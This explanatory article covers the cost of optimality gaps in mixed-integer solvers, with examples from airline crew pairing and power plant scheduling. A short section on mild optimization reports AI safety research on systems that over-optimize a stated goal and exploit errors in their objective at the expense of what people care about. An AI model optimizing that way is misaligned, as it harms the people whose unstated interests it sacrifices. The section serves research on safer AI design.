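# What the last few percent of optimality are worth in scheduling, routing and planning

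## What an optimality gap is and how it converts into money

Mathematical optimization is the search for the best choice among many when a formula scores each choice and a set of rules excludes some of them. Airlines use it to assign aircraft and crews to flights, grid operators to decide which power plants will run tomorrow, and kidney exchange programs to match donors with patients. The software, called a solver, often stops before it has proved that its answer is the best one possible. The people who run it accept the answer anyway, along with an optimality gap, which is the maximum percentage by which the answer could differ from the best one.

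The cost of the gap matters to anyone who pays for crews or fuel. It also matters for mild optimization, a proposal in AI safety research under which an AI system would pursue its goal well without pushing for the most extreme result. Such a system would give up some of what it could have achieved, and industries that already stop short of the best answer offer a way to estimate how much.

### Mixed-integer programs

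Many of these planning problems take the form of a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimization problem in which some of the decisions must be whole numbers. The standard form, as *Introduction and Concepts*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press textbook, sets it out, is:

minimize c·x, subject to Ax ≤ b and l ≤ x ≤ u, with x_j a whole number for every j in a chosen set I.

Here x is the list of decisions and c holds the cost of each. A and b define the rules, such as the capacity of a truck. The lowest and highest values each decision may take are l and u. A variable restricted to 0 and 1 stands for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a warehouse. If no variable has to be a whole number, the problem is a linear program (LP), which solvers usually handle quickly even when it is large.

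A MIP is hard because some of its variables must be whole numbers. In the worst case, the running time of every known general algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, modelled the New England power system with 276 generators and planned 48 hours at a time in hourly steps. Each generator is on or off in each hour, which makes 13,248 yes-or-no decisions and 2 to the power of 13,248 combinations before the rules exclude any.

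### How branch and bound works

No computer can check that many combinations one by one, so commercial solvers such as Gurobi, CPLEX and FICO Xpress are built around branch and bound, a method that discards large groups of them at once.

A small delivery company wants to serve its customers at the lowest cost and must decide, among other things, how many trucks to lease. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the linear program that remains, called the LP relaxation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheapest relaxed plan costs 97 and leases 5.7 trucks. The company cannot lease 5.7 trucks, but dropping a requirement cannot raise the cost of the cheapest plan, so no real plan can cost less than 97. This figure is a bound, a value that the solver has proved no solution can beat.

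Next the solver branches. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, an introduction by the company that sells the Gurobi solver, explains this step with the same value of 5.7. The solver replaces the problem with two smaller ones, one that allows at most 5 trucks and one that requires at least 6. This rules out the plan with 5.7 trucks but keeps every real plan.

Suppose the relaxation with at least 6 trucks costs 102 and gives whole numbers everywhere. The company could carry out this plan, so the plan becomes the incumbent, the best feasible solution found so far. Suppose the relaxation with at most 5 trucks costs 100 but opens four tenths of a depot. That branch may contain a real plan cheaper than 102, but none cheaper than 100. The bound for the whole problem has therefore risen from 97 to 100, the lowest value among the branches.

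The solver now branches on the depot. With the depot closed, the relaxation gives a whole-number plan that costs 101.8, which replaces 102 as the incumbent. With the depot open, the relaxed plan costs 102.5, so every real plan with it open costs more than the incumbent, and the solver drops them all without examining any. No branches remain, so the bound now equals the incumbent, which proves that 101.8 is the optimum.

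Real searches can involve very large numbers of branches, so solvers use techniques to find good incumbents and tighten the bound sooner. Heuristics find good solutions quickly without proving how good they are, for example by rounding variables that are already close to whole numbers and solving for the rest. These solutions serve as early incumbents. Cutting planes are added constraints that raise the bound. In an example adapted from Gurobi, three parcels weigh 7, 4 and 5, and the van carries 15. The parcels weigh 16 together, so the van cannot take all three, but a relaxation may load fifteen sixteenths of each. Adding a rule that the van takes at most two parcels removes this impossible load and excludes no real plan.

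Progress can still stall on either the best solution or the bound. Lecture notes from the University of Southern Denmark list these two problems as separate common causes of long runs, along with linear programs that are slow or numerically troublesome.

### The gap formula

Suppose the company had stopped its solver early, when the incumbent stood at 102 and the bound at 100. Gurobi's *MIPGap*, an entry in the solver's manual, defines the gap as

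gap = |incumbent − bound| / |incumbent|,

which gives 2/102, or 1.96 percent. The textbook chapter defines the gap that solvers typically print during a run with the bound as the divisor, which gives 2/100, or 2 percent exactly. Solvers differ in which convention they follow. The choice hardly matters for small gaps and matters a good deal for large ones: an incumbent of 150 and a bound of 100 make a gap of 33 percent under one convention and 50 percent under the other.

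What the objective includes matters more. If the company's model also included 900 in rent that no plan can change, the incumbent would rise to 1,002 and the bound to 1,000, and the gap would shrink to 0.2 percent with the same amount of money at stake. Sioshansi and Tignor's New England model maximizes welfare, meaning the value of electricity to consumers minus the cost of generating it, so a gap of 1 percent is 1 percent of welfare, which can be a very different sum from 1 percent of generating cost.

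A user can set the solver to stop at a time limit or once the gap falls to a chosen tolerance (0.01 percent by default in Gurobi).

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims about the value of optimization can rest on any of four different percentages. To compare them, suppose that the delivery company's old hand-made plan cost 110, both on paper and in practice, and that the new plan costs 102 on paper but 106 once the trucks have driven it.

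| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gap | Incumbent and bound | 102 and 100: about 2% |
| True loss | Incumbent and true optimum | 102 and 101.8: about 0.2% |
| Saving over a baseline | Earlier plan and incumbent | 110 and 102: about 7.3% |
| Saving that survives execution | Earlier plan and new plan, both as carried out | 110 and 106: about 3.6% |

The reported gap is an upper limit on the true loss, because the optimum always lies between the incumbent and the bound, as Gurobi's *MIP Logging* notes. For this reason, *Introduction and Concepts* calls "optimality gap" a slightly misleading name for a worst-case estimate. The true loss can be far smaller than the gap. For example, Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap?* describes runs in which the solver already has the optimal solution while the gap is still 40 percent. The solver spends the rest of such a run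 proving optimality, and the user cannot tell it from a run in which a much better plan has yet to be found.

Measuring the true loss requires finding the optimum, usually by letting the solver run much longer than the business could wait. Sioshansi and Tignor did this for the New England system, solving it at tolerances of 1 percent, 0.01 percent and 0.0001 percent, and then at zero. When even a long run does not finish, researchers compare against the best known solution, which understates the loss if a better one exists.

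A saving depends heavily on the baseline. The incumbent of 102 saves 7.3 percent over the hand-made plan, but would save about 1 percent over a plan of 103 from an older solver. Neither figure measures the remaining gap to the optimum. The optimal plan would have saved 7.5 percent over the hand-made one, so the incumbent already achieves 8 of the 8.2 units of possible savings.

Some of the planned saving is lost when the plan is carried out, because customers cancel, trucks break down, and the costs in the model were estimates. The actual saving can even be negative, since a plan with every minute of slack removed may cost more on a bad day than a looser plan.

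### From a percentage to a yearly sum

These distinctions give a simple conversion:

yearly value = cost the model controls × reduction in true loss × share that survives execution.

Suppose the company grows until its routing model controls $1 billion a year in wages, fuel and leases. The company stops the solver at a reported gap of 2 percent, and the true loss is 0.2 percent. Running the solver to the optimum every time would cut planned costs by $2 million a year. If half of that saving is realized when the routes are driven, the value is $1 million a year. Multiplying the reported gap by the budget would give $20 million.

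The cost base excludes costs that no plan can change, such as depot rent, and the percentage gap must refer to the same costs as that base. A gap measured on welfare, or on an objective that includes fixed costs, must be converted to an absolute amount before it is applied to a budget.

Comparing two incumbents for the same problem is enough to find the second factor. When a faster solver or a longer run improves the incumbent from 102 to 101.9, the true loss falls by 0.1 whatever the optimum is, because the optimum cancels out of the subtraction. Comparing two reported gaps can be very misleading. If the incumbent stays at 102 while the bound rises from 100 to 101.5, the gap falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, but the company saves nothing because it drives the same routes. The smaller gap is still useful to know, because it lowers the upper limit on what further computing could be worth.

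Evidence on the third factor is harder to get because it requires a record of the operation's actual cost as well as its planned cost. The example assumes a share of one half. The share may also differ between the first large improvement and the last small one, if the last refinements work by using up slack. For problems measured in something other than money, such as transplants or radiation dose, the same multiplication works with that quantity in place of the budget.

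### Mild optimization

Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda on aligning advanced AI systems with their operators' intentions, posed the open problem of mild optimization, which is how to design systems that "don't optimize more than they have to". The reference page *Mild optimization* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a system that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and stops. The concern is that a stated goal rarely covers everything people care about, so a system that pursues it as hard as possible may sacrifice whatever it leaves out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested in 2014 that AI systems might satisfice, or accept any result above a set threshold. Taylor et al. point out that a threshold does not rule out extreme plans, since the first plan a clever system considers may be an extreme one that easily clears it. Jessica Taylor instead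 proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of options drawn from a trusted source. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, announced her paper in *New paper* (2015), it acknowledged that agents that look for good strategies rather than the best ones seem likely to reduce both the benefits and the risks of very capable AI. How much benefit is lost is an empirical question that depends on what the last few percent are worth.

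Recent writing has focused on when the restraint is necessary. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what people want once they optimize hard for it. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can neither specify their intentions perfectly nor train a system to satisfy its specification perfectly, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the preference for "enough" to economic policy, proposing that AI should help meet everyone's needs within environmental limits instead of maximizing GDP.

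*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a qualification that also applies to delivery schedules. If the stated objective misjudges the value of every possible plan by at most ε, the plan that scores best is at most 2ε worse than the truly best plan, because the first may be overrated by ε and the second underrated by ε. For example, if a routing model misprices every plan by at most $1,000, choosing its top-scoring plan loses at most $2,000, however hard the model is optimized. The guarantee fails when the error is small only on the plans people have checked, because hard optimization may reach unchecked plans where the error is much larger.

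## Airline fleet assignment and crew pairing

Airlines have published savings figures for their planning software since the 1980s, so they are a good first test of how much money an optimality gap costs. Once an airline has a timetable, it decides which type of aircraft will fly each leg (a single nonstop flight), routes individual aircraft so that each one gets its maintenance, and then schedules the crews. Airlines usually solve these problems one after another because the combined problem is too large and complex, as Barnhart, Cohn and colleagues explain in *Airline Crew Scheduling*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Transportation Science*.

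### Which aircraft type flies each leg

An airline loses paying passengers if it assigns an aircraft that is too small for a leg, and spends more on flying than necessary if the aircraft is too large. Barnhart (2003), in lecture slides for an MIT course, defines the cost of assigning an aircraft type to a leg as its operating cost plus its spill cost. Spill cost is the average revenue per passenger multiplied by the number of passengers who want to travel but find no seat.

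Suppose, with invented numbers, that 160 people want to take a flight at an average fare of $200. An aircraft with 150 seats costs $10,000 to operate and loses $2,000 in fares by turning 10 people away, for a total of $12,000. An aircraft with 180 seats costs $11,500 and turns nobody away, so it is better by $500. But the airline cannot choose an aircraft for each flight separately, because it owns a limited number of each type, and at every airport the number of arriving aircraft of a type must equal the number departing. Using the larger aircraft on this flight may also leave it at an airport where its next flight has only 90 passengers.

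Delta Air Lines had to assign about 450 aircraft from 10 fleets to over 2,500 domestic legs a day. According to *Coldstart* (1994), a published account of its model, Delta was the first airline to solve a problem of this kind to completion, and it expected to save $300 million over the following three years. That is $100 million a year, or about $110 per leg. This is the projected value of using the model at all, and the last fraction of a percent of optimality would be worth much less.

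Later work on fleet assignment found large gains from improving the objective. A passenger from Charleston to Memphis may fly through Atlanta on one ticket, and Barnhart points out that it is unclear how to divide the revenue between the legs. If the ticket costs $300 and the model credits half to each leg, turning the passenger away because one leg is full appears to cost $150, but the airline loses $300. Itinerary-based models follow passengers over the whole trip, and some also count those who accept another of the airline's flights when their first choice is full. Researchers who built such models estimated the benefit at up to $100 million a year for a major U.S. airline, though this figure also comes from modelling. Solving the older, leg-based model to exact optimality would have recovered this money only by luck, because its objective measured revenue incorrectly.

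### How crews work and what they cost

A pilot can normally fly only one aircraft type or a family of closely related types, so the fleet assignment splits the timetable into a separate crew problem for each fleet. The planner must then build crew pairings, which are sequences of flights that start and end at a crew's home base and usually last one to five days. Each working day in a pairing is called a duty.

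Safety regulations and union contracts limit which pairings are legal. *Airline Crew Scheduling* (Gopalakrishnan and Johnson, 2005), a survey of solution methods, gives typical U.S. values: at least 45 minutes and at most 4 hours between two legs, and at most 12 hours in a duty, with at most 8 of those in the air. Other rules span several days. For example, a crew that flies more than 8 hours within any 24 must get longer rests.

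U.S. airlines pay crews mainly for flying time, but guarantee minimum pay for duties with little flying. Under typical values in the survey, a crew is paid for the largest of the duty's flying time, four sevenths of its elapsed time, or 3 hours. A crew that flies 5 hours in a duty lasting 10.5 hours is therefore paid for 6 hours. The extra hour above flying time is called pay-and-credit. A second guarantee applies to the pairing as a whole.

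The timetable fixes the total flying time, which sets a lower bound on crew pay. The planner can reduce only the pay above that bound, along with related costs such as hotels and meals.

### Choosing pairings that cover every leg

Gopalakrishnan and Johnson illustrate the choice with six daily legs. Legs 1 and 2 connect the crew base A with city B, one in each direction. Legs 3 and 4 do the same for A and city C. Leg 5 runs from B to C, and leg 6 from C to B. Their simplified rules allow six pairings, each with a cost equal to the hours the crew spends away from base without flying.

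| Pairing | Legs, with the overnight rest marked | Cost in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, rest, 2 | 26 |
| 2 | 1, rest, 5, 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, rest, 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 3, 6, rest, 5, 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 3, rest, 6, 2 | 26 |

The standard model for this choice is called set partitioning:

minimize the sum of c_p · y_p over all legal pairings p,

subject to: for every leg i, the sum of y_p over the pairings that contain i equals 1, and every y_p is 0 or 1.

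Here c_p is the cost of pairing p, and y_p is 1 if the airline uses it. The constraints require each leg to be in exactly one chosen pairing.

Only two selections in the example meet this requirement, pairings 1 and 5 or pairings 2 and 6, and each totals 46 hours. Pairing 3 has by far the fewest hours but appears in neither. Every pairing that contains leg 6 also contains leg 3, so choosing pairing 3 would leave leg 6 without a crew.

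### Why there are so many pairings

In the table of constraints, each leg is a row and each pairing is a column, and real problems have far too many columns to list. Most large U.S. airlines run hub-and-spoke networks, in which many flights land at a central airport within a short period and many others leave soon afterwards. If a crew passes through the hub five times and can continue on any of 20 departures each time, a single first flight leads to 3.2 million possible sequences.

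Anbil, Forrest and Pulleyblank (1998), in *Column Generation and the Airline Crew Pairing Problem*, counted the legal pairings for several real fleets. American's Boeing 757s had 251 flights and about 1 million pairings of up to three days. United's Boeing 737s had 773 flights and about 100 trillion pairings of up to four days. The United problem had only 568,000 legal one-day duties, and solution methods make use of this.

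Column generation creates pairings only when they could improve the plan. The solver begins with a small set that covers every leg, even if that set is expensive. In the six-leg example, suppose a crew could fly any single leg and return to its base at a cost of 30 hours (an invented figure). Six such trips would cover the timetable at a cost of 180 hours.

When the solver finds the cheapest plan for the LP relaxation, it also obtains a price for each leg, which measures how much that leg's requirement adds to the total cost. At first every leg has a price of 30. A new pairing is worth adding if it costs less than the total price of its legs. Pairing 5 costs 20 hours and covers four legs with a total price of 120, so the solver adds it, and the plan's cost falls to 80. Legs 1 and 2 still have prices of 30 each, so the solver adds pairing 1, which covers both for 26 hours, and the cost falls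 to 46.

A few more rounds change only the prices, which can settle at 10, 16, 1, 1, 9 and 9 hours for legs 1 to 6. These prices add up to 46, and no available pairing costs less than the total price of its legs. Since any plan must cover every leg once, no plan can cost less than 46 hours, and this lower bound equals the incumbent's cost.

With trillions of possible pairings, the solver cannot check each one against the prices, so it searches a network. Each flight or duty is a link, as is each legal connection, and a pairing is a path that starts and ends at the same crew base. The most useful new pairing is the path with the lowest cost after subtracting the leg prices. Finding it is harder than finding the shortest route on a map, because the solver must also track flying hours, elapsed hours and other quantities that the rules limit. Barnhart, Cohn and colleagues give the example of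 two partial trips that lead to the same flight, one with 3 hours of flying in 8 elapsed hours and the other with 4 hours of flying in 7. Either might turn out better once the day is complete, so the search has to keep both.

Column generation solves the LP relaxation, whose solution may use half of one pairing and half of another. The best whole-number plan may need pairings that column generation left out because they would not improve the relaxation's solution. Some solvers therefore generate new pairings throughout the branch-and-bound search, a method called branch and price. They often branch on connections, so that one branch requires a crew to go directly from flight r to flight s and the other forbids it. Barnhart and colleagues write that these methods are still heuristic for all but the smallest problems.

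### What American Airlines saved

American Airlines relied on a simpler method, the trip reevaluation and improvement program (TRIP). TRIP starts from a complete plan and picks roughly five of its pairings. It lists every legal pairing that crews could fly using the same legs, solves the resulting small set-partitioning problem to optimality, and puts the result back into the plan. It then repeats the process with another few pairings. TRIP always has a usable plan, but it can get stuck at one that no small exchange improves even though a much better plan exists. It also produces no bound, so the airline cannot tell from the run whether TRIP has got stuck.

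The company's specialists reported in *Recent Advances in Crew-Pairing Optimization at American Airlines* (1991) that TRIP saved more than $20 million a year. They had sold it to 10 major airlines and one railroad. Gopalakrishnan and Johnson put American's spending on crews at $1.3 billion in 1991, so the saving was about 1.5 percent of crew costs.

Gershkoff (1989), in *Optimizing Flight Crew Schedules*, estimated that American saved $18 million a year relative to "the enumeration methods previously used". The 1991 figure probably extends this comparison. A passage quoted on a University of Washington lecture slide, *Big Bucks!*, describes savings of more than $20 million a year over the previous five years, and about 6,000 hours of computer time during 1989 and 1990.

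The 1.5 percent is therefore a saving over a baseline, and it doesn't show how much more an optimal plan would have saved. Gershkoff thought, on what he called intuitive evidence, that the program already found the optimum for fleets with up to 200 flights a day. He thought larger fleets offered additional savings. Later versions of TRIP solved larger subproblems, which lowers the risk of getting stuck at a local optimum. According to Gopalakrishnan and Johnson, American used TRIP to reach global optima for some smaller fleets and came close for larger ones.

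### What proof added

In *Solving Airline Crew Scheduling Problems by Branch-and-Cut* (1993), Hoffman and Padberg tested their branch-and-cut method on 68 real crew scheduling problems. The method adds cutting planes to branch and bound, and it can run until it proves that a plan is optimal.

Some of the 68 problems included base constraints, which are contractual requirements on how much work each crew base receives. Planners had previously left these out of the model when building schedules, so they could not tell how far their final schedules were from the optimum. Hoffman and Padberg reported cheaper schedules that crews also preferred, because crews spent more of their duty time flying and less waiting on the ground.

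Proving that a heuristic's plan is optimal doesn't reduce crew pay, but the airline then knows that further computing on that problem is pointless, and researchers can use the result as a reliable standard for judging faster methods. If the plan isn't optimal, comparing it with the optimum shows exactly how much more the airline could save.

The method's largest problems had 825 flights and 1.05 million pairings, all listed in advance, according to *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases* (Aggarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2020). Barnhart and colleagues class the method among those that list only some of the legal pairings. A plan that is optimal for a partial list could still be worse than one that uses an unlisted pairing, so the proof of optimality covers only the listed pairings.

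### Larger networks and wider problems

Slow computation was a serious obstacle for years. Anbil, Forrest and Pulleyblank describe a 1989 test on an 837-flight problem from American Airlines, in which a standard linear programming method took 398 minutes to solve the relaxation over 250,000 pairings. Sprint, a method that works through the pairings in small batches, took 21.5 minutes on the same computer. Barnhart and colleagues report that about a decade later, a problem with 300 legs in a hub-and-spoke network could still take 10 to 20 hours of processor time to solve even approximately.

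Recent solvers handle much larger networks, mostly by giving up exactness. *A Novel Column Generation Heuristic for Airline Crew Pairing Optimization* (Aggarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) tests a solver called AirCROP on a U.S. airline's network with over 4,200 flights, 15 crew bases and more than a billion possible pairings. AirCROP generates pairings partly at random and partly from known features of good plans, such as crews rarely traveling as passengers. It found cheaper plans than standard column generation did using an exact search for new pairings.

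That result compares two incumbents, so it does not measure how far either is from the optimum. An exact search proves a bound when it finds no further useful pairing, as in the six-leg example, but a heuristic search may have missed one. The company that sponsored the research checked AirCROP against the best plan known in practice for the same flights.

Exact methods remain possible on smaller networks, and researchers have used them to solve several planning stages together. Korte and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *An aircraft and schedule integrated approach to crew scheduling*, combined aircraft routing, crew pairing and changes to departure times for a European low-cost airline. Their branch-and-price method covered the airline's full week of 926 flights, reduced crew duties by 10 percent and improved measures of crew efficiency by up to 1.5 percent. Like many European carriers, this airline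 pays pilots regardless of the hours they fly, so it has no excess pay to cut and gains by needing fewer crews.

These gains came from removing restrictions that the separate planning stages impose. Barnhart and colleagues describe a similar experiment on large fleets at a U.S. airline. Allowing each departure to move by up to 5 minutes cut pay-and-credit by 25 percent on average, and allowing 10 minutes cut it by 35 percent. Korte and Yorke-Smith also cite a 2011 study in which building pairings and individual rosters together saved about 4 percent, though it left out commitments such as training and holidays. Solving the pairing problem alone to a zero gap yields none of these savings, because the restrictions are part of that problem.

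### Planned cost and flown cost

Pairing models assume that every flight leaves on time. *A Stochastic Model of Airline Operations* (Rosenberger, Schaefer and colleagues, 2002) calls this an optimistic scenario that rarely occurs and argues that planners should judge a schedule by how it performs in operation.

Barnhart and colleagues report that for U.S. crews on large fleets, planned pay-and-credit is typically below 1 percent of flying time but averages 4 percent once the airline has flown the schedule. For smaller fleets it rises from about 3 percent to 8 percent. Delayed crews still receive at least the pay for their original schedule, and may earn more if the delay adds flying or waiting time. The airline may also have to call in reserve crews. Large fleets are more sensitive to delays because their plans contain many tight connections, and one missed connection can delay several later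 flights.

A crew schedule that is cheaper on paper can cost more in operation, because a pairing with no excess pay (pay-and-credit) has almost no spare time between flights, and a late arrival quickly becomes a late departure. Researchers using the airline simulator SimAir replaced each pairing's planned cost with its expected cost under random delays. They found that schedules performed better under delays when few pairings had zero excess pay and when the excess was spread evenly. *Airline Crew Scheduling Under Uncertainty* (2005) reports tests on three fleets, in which schedules built to allow for disruptions performed better in a model of operations. These results come from simulation, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size in dollars.

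Most airlines plan with stricter rules than the law requires, such as longer minimum rests. This raises the planned cost of the best available schedule but leaves room to repair it when something goes wrong.

### What one percent of crew cost is worth

American's $1.3 billion crew bill dates from 1991. U.S. consumer prices have more than doubled since then, so the bill would be roughly $3 billion today, and the actual figure is probably higher because the airline has grown. Georgia Tech's *American Airlines*, which describes a spring 2025 student project, gives nearly 6,800 flights a day, including those of regional partners. It still presents crew pairing as a hard problem in which small improvements are valuable.

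One percent of $3 billion is $30 million a year, and 0.1 percent is $3 million, so the common claim that one percent is worth millions is arithmetically correct. It is harder to determine how much of that percent better pairing can still save. The table applies the percentages for large U.S. fleets to the same $3 billion, treating all of it as flying pay, which overstates each sum somewhat.

| Quantity | Share of flying pay | Yearly sum |
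|---|---|---|
| All planned excess pay | Under 1% | Under $30 million |
| A tenth of a percent | 0.1% | $3 million |
| Gain from moving departures by up to 5 minutes | Under 0.25% | Under $7.5 million |
| Excess pay after the schedule is flown | About 4% | About $120 million |

A perfect pairing plan could save at most the planned excess, because airlines must still pay crews for their flying. American's 1.5 percent saving was larger than that whole excess, so a large fleet that already plans this well cannot save as much through better pairing alone. Airlines could find some further savings in hotels, meals, the number of reserve crews and changes to the timetable.

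Disruptions add about 3 percent of flying pay, or $90 million on the same base. An airline with thin profit margins has good reason to pursue the remaining $3 million from a tighter plan, but it loses money if that plan raises the cost of disruptions by more than one thirtieth.

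## Power plant scheduling: what tighter solutions have saved

The airline figures mostly compare new software with old. In electricity, one system operator has also estimated what it saved by tightening its gap tolerance without changing its method. System operators are the companies that run regional power grids and their markets in the United States. PJM runs a grid that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, CAISO runs most of California's, and MISO covers much of the Midwest and part of the South.

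### Deciding which plants run

Each day a system operator collects offers from power plants and bids from buyers for the following day. It then decides which plants will run in which hours to meet demand at the lowest cost. This is the unit commitment problem. The operator then sets the output of each chosen plant, a step called economic dispatch. Dispatch alone is usually a linear program, but the on-or-off decisions make the whole problem a MIP.

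A power plant has costs that grow with its output, mostly for fuel, and a separate cost each time it starts. Starting a cold plant costs more than restarting one that is still hot. Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott, who worked for PJM and its software supplier AREVA, describe a model with separate costs for hot, intermediate and cold starts. Each type of start needs its own yes-or-no variable for every plant and hour.

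Physical limits restrict the choice further. Many plants, once switched on or off, must stay that way for a minimum number of hours. They can raise or lower their output only at a certain speed, the ramp rate. The operator also needs reserves, meaning spare capacity that can replace a plant that fails.

Finally, the schedule must not overload any transmission line, even after a line or plant breaks down. PJM's software alternates between a program that chooses the plants and one that tests the resulting power flows against a list of possible failures. If a line would overload, the software adds a constraint for it and solves the commitment problem again. Streiffert and colleagues report that the process generally settles after two or three rounds.

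### Lagrangian relaxation

Before MIP solvers became fast enough, most operators used Lagrangian relaxation (LR). Each plant's own limits are fairly easy to handle separately, but the requirement that total output equal demand links the plants together. LR replaces this requirement with a price for electricity in each hour. The software finds the most profitable schedule for each plant at those prices, raises the price in hours with too little power, lowers it in hours with too much, and repeats.

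An example with invented numbers shows where this can go wrong. Demand is 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour, and three plants are available.

| Plant | Largest output | Running cost per megawatt-hour | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 MW | $20 | None |
| B | 50 MW | $30 | $600 |
| C | 30 MW | $55 | None |

Plant A should run at full output, which costs $1,600. Plant B can supply the other 20 MW for $1,200, including its start-up cost, and plant C can do so for $1,100. The optimal schedule therefore runs A and C and costs $2,700.

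Plant B makes a profit only when the price is above $42, because its start-up cost adds $12 per megawatt-hour even at full output. At $41, only A runs and supply is 20 MW short. At $43, both plants run at full output and supply is 30 MW too high. No price makes supply equal 100 MW, so the software has to repair the schedule. If it keeps B on and turns its output down, the schedule costs $2,800, which is $100 more than the optimum.

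LR does provide a lower bound. At a price of $42, buyers would pay $4,200 for the 100 MW, and the plants could earn at most $1,760 in profit, all at plant A. The cost of any schedule equals the payment minus the profits, so no schedule can cost less than $2,440. That bound is $260 below the optimum, and more rounds of price changes cannot close the gap. A MIP solver closes it by branching on plant B. The best schedule costs $2,700 with B off and $2,800 with B on, so $2,700 is optimal.

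On a system with hundreds of plants, each plant is a small part of the total, so the mismatch usually matters much less. AREVA's version of LR committed plants in order of increasing price until there was enough reserve, then solved a linear program for the dispatch. This avoided many of LR's usual difficulties, but the method, like the airline program TRIP, could not calculate a bound.

### How the operators changed over

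As Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren explain, LR was for years the only practical method for problems as large as a system operator's. Its running time and memory grow roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, while those of a MIP can grow exponentially. But each additional rule made LR harder to maintain. Every transmission limit needed another price to adjust. Combined-cycle plants, which reuse the exhaust heat of gas turbines to drive a steam turbine, violated LR's assumption that the software can schedule each generating unit separately. In a MIP, engineers could often add such rules as a few more constraints.

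PJM had started with about 500 generating units and was clearing more than 1,100 by the time Streiffert and colleagues wrote. In late 2002 it began discussing mixed-integer programming (MIP) with its software suppliers. Solvers had become much faster by then. On a 17-unit, one-day problem, CPLEX 3.0 took 1,687 seconds and CPLEX 6.5 took 98 on the same kind of computer. Most of the speedup came from better cutting planes and heuristics, and the newer version explored 281 branches instead of 15,637.

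PJM announced in June 2004 that its new MIP software would save customers an estimated $56 million. This was a forecast, as the software went into production that August, and some accounts date its commercial use from 2005. CAISO began using MIP in April 2009, when it opened a redesigned market.

The first comparisons did not suggest that LR had been wasting much money on ordinary days. Streiffert and colleagues ran both methods on a day-ahead problem with 885 units. The MIP stopped at its 600-second limit with a gap of 0.02 percent, and LR found a slightly better schedule. They reported a difference of $5,682, although their printed totals differ by $44,318. Even the larger figure is about 0.02 percent of the objective.

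LR did much worse than the MIP on a seven-day problem with 593 units, which PJM used to check that enough plants would be available. LR got stuck at a local optimum, and its best schedule cost $119.0 million. The MIP found one for $99.9 million, 16 percent less. Streiffert and colleagues add that the two methods were typically much closer on this kind of problem. Still, an operator that solves a new problem every day can save a lot by avoiding a few very bad schedules.

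Ireland's market operator, SEM-O, made a broader comparison in *Solver Choice in the SEM* (2010), which covers 170 cases from the all-island single electricity market. The market used Lagrangian relaxation (LR) by default and kept a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver as a backup. The MIP schedules had lower production costs in over 83 percent of the cases. SEM-O gave the solver five minutes at first, allowed ten or thirty if it missed the tolerance, and concluded that five minutes gave the best return. It also judged the LR schedules very good compared with MIP schedules produced under these time limits.

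SEM-O found that the MIP schedules led to higher costs for consumers in over 57 percent of the cases. The solver minimizes the cost of producing the power, but a later step in the software calculates the single price that all buyers pay, so a schedule that costs less to produce can lead to a higher price. Sioshansi and colleagues note that the choice between schedules with nearly equal costs also changes the profits of individual plants.

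### A test problem with a negative cost

PJM's engineers considered an optimality gap of 0.1 percent acceptable for the day-ahead market and 0.5 percent for the longer reliability check. They argued that they could not defend even a 1 percent gap to the companies whose plants the schedule left out.

Streiffert and colleagues tested the day-ahead standard on a problem with 593 units and 48 hours, which had about 638,000 variables and 616,000 constraints. CPLEX 7.1 spent 134 seconds on the LP relaxation and then ran until its limit of 1,800 seconds without reaching a 0.1 percent gap. On the same type of processor, CPLEX 9.0 reached it in 386 seconds using only cutting planes, without branching.

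The final schedule had an objective value of minus $260,351,581. The value is negative because the model subtracts the value of the bids it accepts from the cost of the power. Buyers in the day-ahead market make these bids by stating the highest price they are willing to pay, and the model treats sales to neighboring regions the same way. Minimizing this objective is equivalent to maximizing the total benefit to buyers and sellers, as in the New England model of Sioshansi and Tignor.

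The tolerance of 0.1 percent therefore applies to about $260 million of net benefit, and allows a loss of up to $260,000 over the two days. The size of that loss relative to generation cost depends on the bids. For example, with invented numbers, if the accepted bids are worth $400 million and the power costs $140 million to generate, the net benefit is $260 million and the permitted loss is 0.19 percent of generation cost.

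If buyers had bid $800 million for the same power, the net benefit would be $660 million. The same tolerance would then allow a loss of $660,000, or 0.47 percent of generation cost, even though the plants were the same. If buyers had bid only $145 million, the tolerance would allow a loss of $5,000, and the solver might run for hours trying to meet it.

In these runs, the best schedule CPLEX 9.0 found was $99,685 better than the best one version 7.1 found, or roughly $50,000 for each day in the problem. The difference is 0.04 percent of the objective.

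The seven-day problem has a positive cost because it uses a fixed demand forecast instead of buyers' bids. When the MIP solver found its $99.9 million schedule, the gap was 0.44 percent. The rest of the run reduced the gap to 0.34 percent by raising the lower bound, without improving the schedule.

Engineers can solve problems this long faster, with some loss of precision, by modelling later days in less detail. Streiffert and colleagues kept hourly steps for the first two days of the same problem, then used steps of two and later four hours. The solver finished in 307 seconds instead of 1,348 and reported a cost 0.03 percent higher. With much coarser steps, it finished in 120 seconds and reported a cost 0.8 percent lower. That difference was outside the tolerance and probably reflects detail lost from the model more than any real saving.

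### What the operators said they saved

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the U.S. regulator of wholesale electricity, surveyed the system operators in 2010 about their software. Its staff paper, FERC (2011), collects the operators' own estimates of what they had saved or expected to save.

| Operator and change | Estimated yearly saving | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISO, adopting MIP in 2009 | $27 million | A new solver, introduced together with a redesigned market |
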